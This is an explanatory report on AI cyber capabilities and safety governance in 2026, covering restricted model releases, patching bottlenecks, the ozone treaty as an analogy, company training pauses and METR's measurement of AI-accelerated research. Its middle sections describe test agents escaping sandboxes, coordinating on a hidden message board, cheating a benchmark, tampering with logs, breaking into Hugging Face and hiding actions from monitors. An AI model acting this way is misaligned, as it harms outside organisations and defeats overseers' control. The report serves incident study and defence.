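The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the model's restricted release to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold its language model GPT-2 while publicising its dangers.

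AISI's tests answer part of this criticism. They show that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at carrying out simulated attacks, which was Anthropic's main concern. They provide less evidence about its ability to find new flaws in real software, where most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners. Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6, but it was checking a different version of Firefox and may have put in more effort. Schneier is right that outsiders need more data to settle this.

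In early autumn, Lambert went further and argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have sped up an existing trend. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out.

Some security specialists called what happened next "Black October". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes a criminal who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and severe flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Lambert still largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and now doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack.

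His original argument also has a gap, because the quiet month came after defenders had had five months' notice and so doesn't show what would have happened in April. But the low number of open-source patches makes it hard to attribute much of the quiet to Project Glasswing. Its biggest effect may have been inside the partner companies, which have published little about their repairs.

The decision to restrict the model was still reasonable given the evidence available in April, because Anthropic could easily undo it. The restriction mostly hurt the company and defenders outside the programme, who had to manage with weaker tools. A modest chance of severe harm was enough to justify the restriction for a few months.

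### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets fixed levels at which a model's hacking skills require more protection. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a precaution according to the model's system card. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating.

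Two days later OpenAI began giving the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview entirely, while OpenAI withheld only the most dangerous uses of Astra. OpenAI's approach gives the public the rest of the model's benefits, but it depends on safeguards holding up when people try to get round them.

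Both times, OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had reached the level, as Anthropic did when it switched on its ASL-3 protections in 2025. Acting early saves the months that proof would take. But the two ratings came only about seven months apart. If OpenAI had waited for the High rating to start a protection that takes twelve months, it would have finished about five months after Astra was rated Critical. A High rating therefore leaves enough time for filters and access controls, but not for new secure buildings or hardware.

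### What limits the speed of repair

A company can pay for more computing power and find more flaws the same day, but it cannot train an experienced security engineer that fast. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders struggling with attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms all at once. *Black October* (Sundararajan) points out that the repairs to PHP depended heavily on volunteers. Low-quality AI-written reports use up the same people's time. If a project is overloaded, paying for another maintainer, or for someone to check reports before they reach the project, would probably prevent more harm than another search for flaws.

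Defenders can also decide what to leave until later. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that people had catalogued about 95,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, but only around 200 were on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. An office with limited staff can sensibly start with those 200, but a flaw is listed only after somebody has exploited it, so the list provides no early warning. The American standards agency NIST uses a broader rule because it can no longer analyse every reported flaw in detail. It prioritises known exploited flaws and flaws in software that is critical or that the federal government uses, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

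Some of the delay comes from routine scheduling, and companies can remove it with little effort. Oracle used to release most of its security patches every three months and now releases them monthly. A patch that is ready at a random time waits an average of six weeks for a quarterly release but only two weeks for a monthly one, so customers get it about a month sooner even if engineers work no faster.

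Testing is harder to shorten. In April 2026, a Microsoft security update made some Windows servers restart repeatedly, and the company had to issue emergency fixes. Help Net Security does not blame haste, but the failure shows why hospitals and banks test updates before installing them. After a patch breaks a server, an administrator may wait longer to install the next one.

Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished testing them. Installing early makes sense for a machine that faces the internet and is easy to restore, but much less sense for one that runs a hospital's equipment. The same roundup describes attackers whose AI system can turn a newly released patch into a working attack with no human help. If that becomes common,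 the six weeks allowed for installation in the earlier example will be far too long.

The PHP repair shows how a hurried response can go wrong. The maintainers announced the flaws about 18 hours before the patch was due, to give website owners time to prepare. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, somebody then accidentally released a video that let others work out the problem, and a security company published its own fix six hours early. Governments advised organisations to take affected websites offline until they could patch them. The official patch did not cover older versions of PHP, so many sites had to wait longer. Advance notice would have been safer if the maintainers had waited until patches for every widely used version were ready, even if that had delayed the announcement by a few days.

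## When harm arrives before protection

A government that misses its chance to prepare can still stop whatever is causing the harm, or build the protection quickly once everyone can see the need. The best-known success of this kind is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It came late, but governments then tightened it unusually fast.

### How governments tightened the ozone treaty

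Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

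Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

Nobody had measured a loss of ozone when the United States, Sweden and a few other countries banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s. Then the danger seemed to shrink. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2% to 4%. Modelers predicted that the loss would be slow. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980.

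In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The models had not predicted the drop because they left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

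In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, explains in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators did not base the treaty on the Antarctic ozone hole because scientists had not yet agreed on what caused it. Within weeks of the signing, measurements from aircraft pointed clearly to chlorine as the cause.

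Halving CFC use would not have been enough. But the treaty required its members to review the cuts at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the latest science. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of all members' total consumption could tighten the cuts on chemicals the treaty already covered. The change would bind every member without each parliament having to ratify it. In June 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for rich countries.

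The treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis, and a phase-out followed less than three years later. Because the treaty had a rule for tightening the cuts, members didn't have to negotiate a new treaty each time the evidence got worse. There were also few producers, and DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty made it harder to profit by staying out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

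Even this response could not undo the harm quickly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty projects that ozone over Antarctica will not recover to its 1980 level until around 2066.

Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. But DuPont could give up CFCs and sell other chemicals, while OpenAI has no substitute for frontier models to sell. There is also no AI treaty that members can tighten by a vote.

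### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, without the safeguards it uses for customers, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

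Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this and the message board | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
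| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet through other flaws | Nothing, as nobody had noticed |
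| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as nobody had noticed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed sooner. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its main systems, according to a summary of the company's timeline on Philipp Dubach's website. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

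In this case the evidence came early enough, but it didn't reach people who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI also already had protective software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

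### What investigators found afterwards

OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days. About 1,200 agents used a message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, partly by tampering with logs.

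According to a public description of the test that some agents had found, the scorer also checks how a model got its answer. Agents that already had the right answer therefore went on attacking Hugging Face. This was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the answer.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Not all agents took part, and some refused after recognising that the others were attacking a real company.

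OpenAI also reviewed the prototype's training. Over one run, the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task, and the company had sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for doing so. This probing was a precursor to the break-in, but OpenAI measured it only afterwards.

The victims included four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). As OpenAI reviewed more of its records, it told more organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, reaching more than 100 by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

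Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one. The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, so at least three months passed between the first test and the disclosure. ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) points out that the models in both companies' cases had internet access from the start, because someone had granted it deliberately or by mistake. Those cases are weaker evidence that a model can escape, but they still show that models will attack outsiders.

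The outside investigation had limits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the American agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But six days is a short time to investigate an incident involving more than 70,000 messages. METR now wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

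### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI held back its own models several times in 2026 while it improved its safeguards.

| When | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early summer | A long-running model got round its sandbox and a security scanner | Staff use of that model | Not stated | New safeguards had to catch the earlier misbehaviour in replays |
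| Late July | The Hugging Face break-in | Use of frontier models on research computers where they could run code or reach the internet | Varied by project | Each project had to meet stricter security rules |
| August | The break-in, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
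| August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs that models behaved well and safeguards worked |
| 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Fixes for flaws found in an attack on OpenAI's own defences |

The first pause shows that a company can learn from one incident and still miss the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to post its work on a public website. OpenAI built a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can interrupt it, then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that it might be linked to the Hugging Face attack. The new safeguards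 may have worked well for staff using the model, but they didn't cover the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pauses. Smaller training runs continued, and the company moved safety research to the new systems first. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The announcement does not give a score or failure rate that the smaller runs had to reach before the largest one could start, so outsiders could not judge whether they had.

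During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It also moved training offline, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The conclusion also relies on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, announced that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from those monitors. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the flaws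 affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic also paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside parties and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks, this time without an incident prompting the decision.

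OpenAI's pauses were short because the missing protections were quick to build. Two weeks is long enough to close network connections and extend a monitor to more projects, but it would hardly help in reaching the highest level of security for model weights, which may take five years.

A company that pauses alone can also achieve more here than Anthropic's argument against unilateral pauses suggests. If the danger is that a company's own agents will escape during training, stopping the training removes that company's share of the risk, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic dropped its old promise partly because careless rivals would continue, which is a strong objection when the danger is misuse of a capability that rivals also sell.

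### Whether visible harm makes people act

Some people expect a shocking but limited AI incident, a "warning shot", to bring about the protections that arguments could not. Others doubt it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no signal will alert everyone at once that it is time to act. He drew on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room while people filled in forms. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because each person knows that everyone else has heard it. Without an alarm for AI, people could keep treating each new sign of danger as ambiguous.

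The researcher Katja Grace replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people deal with many dangers without such an alarm. Evidence and argument can change opinion gradually, so people may still act in time without one decisive moment.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was pessimistic for another reason. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he pointed out that the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people but didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Even a clear warning may not help if institutions can't turn concern into sensible policy.

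The Hugging Face break-in is a limited test of these views. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", as did Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one we get. The agents left thousands of readable messages in July, but more capable ones might leave less evidence.

The companies responded fastest. Within weeks, OpenAI had paused training and paid for more monitoring. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies had not agreed to slow down together,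 and in November some researchers called for a full pause.

Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported the same day that he had also refused to slow AI down (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both predate the break-in. In Europe, a law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Legislators had agreed on it before OpenAI's role became public, so it was not a response to that news, but it left Europe with less protection in the short term.

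So far, Soares's pessimism fits the American government better than it fits the companies. Grace is partly right too, because several leaders who were racing to build AI publicly called for a slower pace. But the effect of the break-in is hard to separate from other causes. OpenAI paused partly because Astra was so capable, and ABC7 also mentions that an AI safety researcher resigned shortly before the executives' warnings.

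Yudkowsky's point about ambiguity also holds up fairly well. After the incidents, Carnegie Mellon professor Sauvik Das told ABC News that he had not yet seen a convincing account of how AI could cause a catastrophe on its own, and a break-in that did limited damage doesn't refute him. The companies could do more to settle the matter. Tech Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in September. Nathan Calvin of Encode agreed with much of Pachocki's essay, but replied that OpenAI should publish far more of the evidence behind its worries if it wants others to act with it.

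The ozone case suggests that people respond to visible harm sooner when they already have a way to act. By 1990 the treaty's members could vote for deeper cuts, and producers were developing substitutes. OpenAI also had monitors that it could extend to more projects. Governments had no comparable measure ready for AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that countries should build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the legal and technical capacity to jointly halt dangerous AI development. They think people who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build it. But it would be expensive, and some people would fear that governments would use it too readily. Barnett and Scher also list what a good emergency plan for AI companies and governments would look like as an open research question.

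### What to do in the first days

The incidents of 2026 suggest that such a plan should first aim to contain the harm, which requires knowing where the dangerous system is running. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 of the folders the agents used for messages. But the company didn't shut down the prototype and closely related systems until 23 July, and on 29 July it found another version still running. It is now building a tool to stop tests across the company.

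Someone also has to be willing to stop the work before the facts are clear. On 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a pause costs $100,000 and the escape it would prevent costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an escape is above 1%. The rule can therefore make sense even if most alerts are false.

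The alert may take up to 30 minutes, so a pause could come an hour after the monitor detects a problem. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from controlling one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. An hour may be too slow for more capable agents, and OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically if nobody responds.

Responders should preserve evidence before they clean up. OpenAI had saved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys in them. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after suffering its own break-in. This helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same attack.

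Responders also need tools that will work in an emergency. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial AI models could not distinguish Hugging Face's responders from attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events. It has since joined OpenAI's programme that gives trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but arranging this access before the attack would have been better.

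People who may have been harmed need to be told quickly, even if the cause is uncertain. OpenAI warned Hugging Face before it had confirmed that its own agents were behind the attack, and Hugging Face's reply provided much of the confirmation. Software makers also need to be told about flaws in their products, and a fix protects users only once it reaches them. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their code in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version.

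A pause can start broad and then narrow. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped nearly everything on its research computers that looked risky, then cleared each project separately. Safe work could resume without waiting for the most dangerous project, which made the pause less disruptive and so easier to maintain for the dangerous projects. Anyone who wanted to restart a project had to justify doing so, a reversal from June, when the burden of proof had been on those who wanted to stop.

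The condition for restarting should cover the whole danger as well as the flaw that caused the incident. In early July OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Tests based on the last incident can also miss the wider danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in a test inspired by the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Yet in UK AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

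A company should publish its condition for resuming when the pause begins, so that it cannot quietly weaken the condition once the delay becomes expensive. For the September pause, OpenAI could have promised to resume only after outside testers had checked the repairs and had spent a week trying and failing to reach the internet unnoticed. That might have added a week or two to the 11-day pause.

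## A current case: evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, long enough to repair a sandbox. A few weeks would matter much more if AI models were speeding up the research that produces their successors. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far that this is happening at Anthropic.

### Why faster research shortens every lead time

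In an earlier example, the danger level was a time horizon of sixteen hours, the best models' horizon doubled every four months, and protection took twelve months, so work had to start when the horizon reached two hours. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the horizon would double every two months and go from two hours to sixteen in six months, so the protection would be six months late. To finish on time, the government would have had to start at a horizon of fifteen minutes, when few people would have believed the warning.

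The pace might also keep rising as better models speed up research further. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, especially when people no longer take part in it. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and that pace doubles every six months. A year's progress at the old pace would then take about four and a half months, compared with six if the pace stayed at double.

AI can also speed up some protections, for example by helping engineers write a monitor or patch a program, but it does much less to shorten a treaty negotiation or the construction of a secure data centre. The slowest protections would therefore fall furthest behind.

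### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

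Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, headcounts, internal surveys, records of the computing power it used for training, and about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of them.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell whether safety research gets a fair share of the computing power.

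### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one score. An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. It assumes that the share of a test a model gets right follows a curve such as this:

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

*a* measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Software finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the known results, which lets researchers compare models that took different tests.

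METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in one year as in the two years before it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Part of this evidence comes from models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone who looked only at released models could have dismissed the change as a single jump.

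But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the uncertainty in the scale. The scale is partly a choice, since nobody can directly observe how much harder one test is than another. If the index places the hardest tests too far apart, the newest models will seem to have advanced faster than they did. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

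METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. A company can improve quickly by learning to do what others already do, without the whole field moving faster.

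Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

### How much of the extra speed comes from AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The table uses the same 80% for the other estimates, though METR's guess was only about Anthropic's current pace.

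| Estimate | Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the share. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's speedup. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This finding and METR's finding about compute could both be true, because a company can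 also spend on staff, data and experiments.

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

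Even if the polls were accurate, Anthropic would not be improving its models twelve times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and training runs. If a fraction *f* of a project is work that AI makes *k* times faster, the speed-up for the whole project is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes 55% of a project twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast.

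In April, after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had made a related point. It argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having every employee work at four times their normal speed, including in meetings and while thinking. A gain that large would have been a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner.

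AI could get around the limit in the formula by choosing better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each training run. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described early signs that this could change. It also didn't expect a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

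### What Anthropic kept out of the public report

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that something was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it.

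Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

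Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have liked fewer of them but thinks the report was worth having even so. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Releasing all the redacted evidence might not settle the argument, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. For now, readers who trust METR have good reason to believe that the pace has roughly doubled. Those who rely only on the published numbers can be fairly sure that scores are rising faster, but not by how much.

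### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which the company treats as roughly a doubling of the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report, AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement.

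The private version of the same report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

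In its formal review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' study and concluded, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

METR's published figures do not settle whether Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research has been crossed. METR estimates AI's own contribution at about 1.7, but with a range that easily includes two. If Anthropic responded to doubt here as it did with its biological protections in May 2025, it would treat the threshold as crossed. This may matter in practice, because the delays Anthropic still promises apply only to models past that threshold.

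In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, made in its February Risk Report, that the danger from automated research was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. METR also thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all the research itself.

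Anthropic's second measure is an index of who does the work. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't directly measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

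OpenAI's highest threshold is much harder to reach. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A twofold speed-up would fall well short of that threshold, even though it would halve everyone's time to prepare.

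### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At roughly this level, a company would rather have AI researchers working without humans than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median date had previously been around 2030.

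They started with the estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which surprised them. In August, even the fastest version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The estimate was also five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, although events in 2025 had lagged behind that scenario.

They then kept only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate, and checked the result against simpler methods.

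| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the capability index helps with software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
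| Extend self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |

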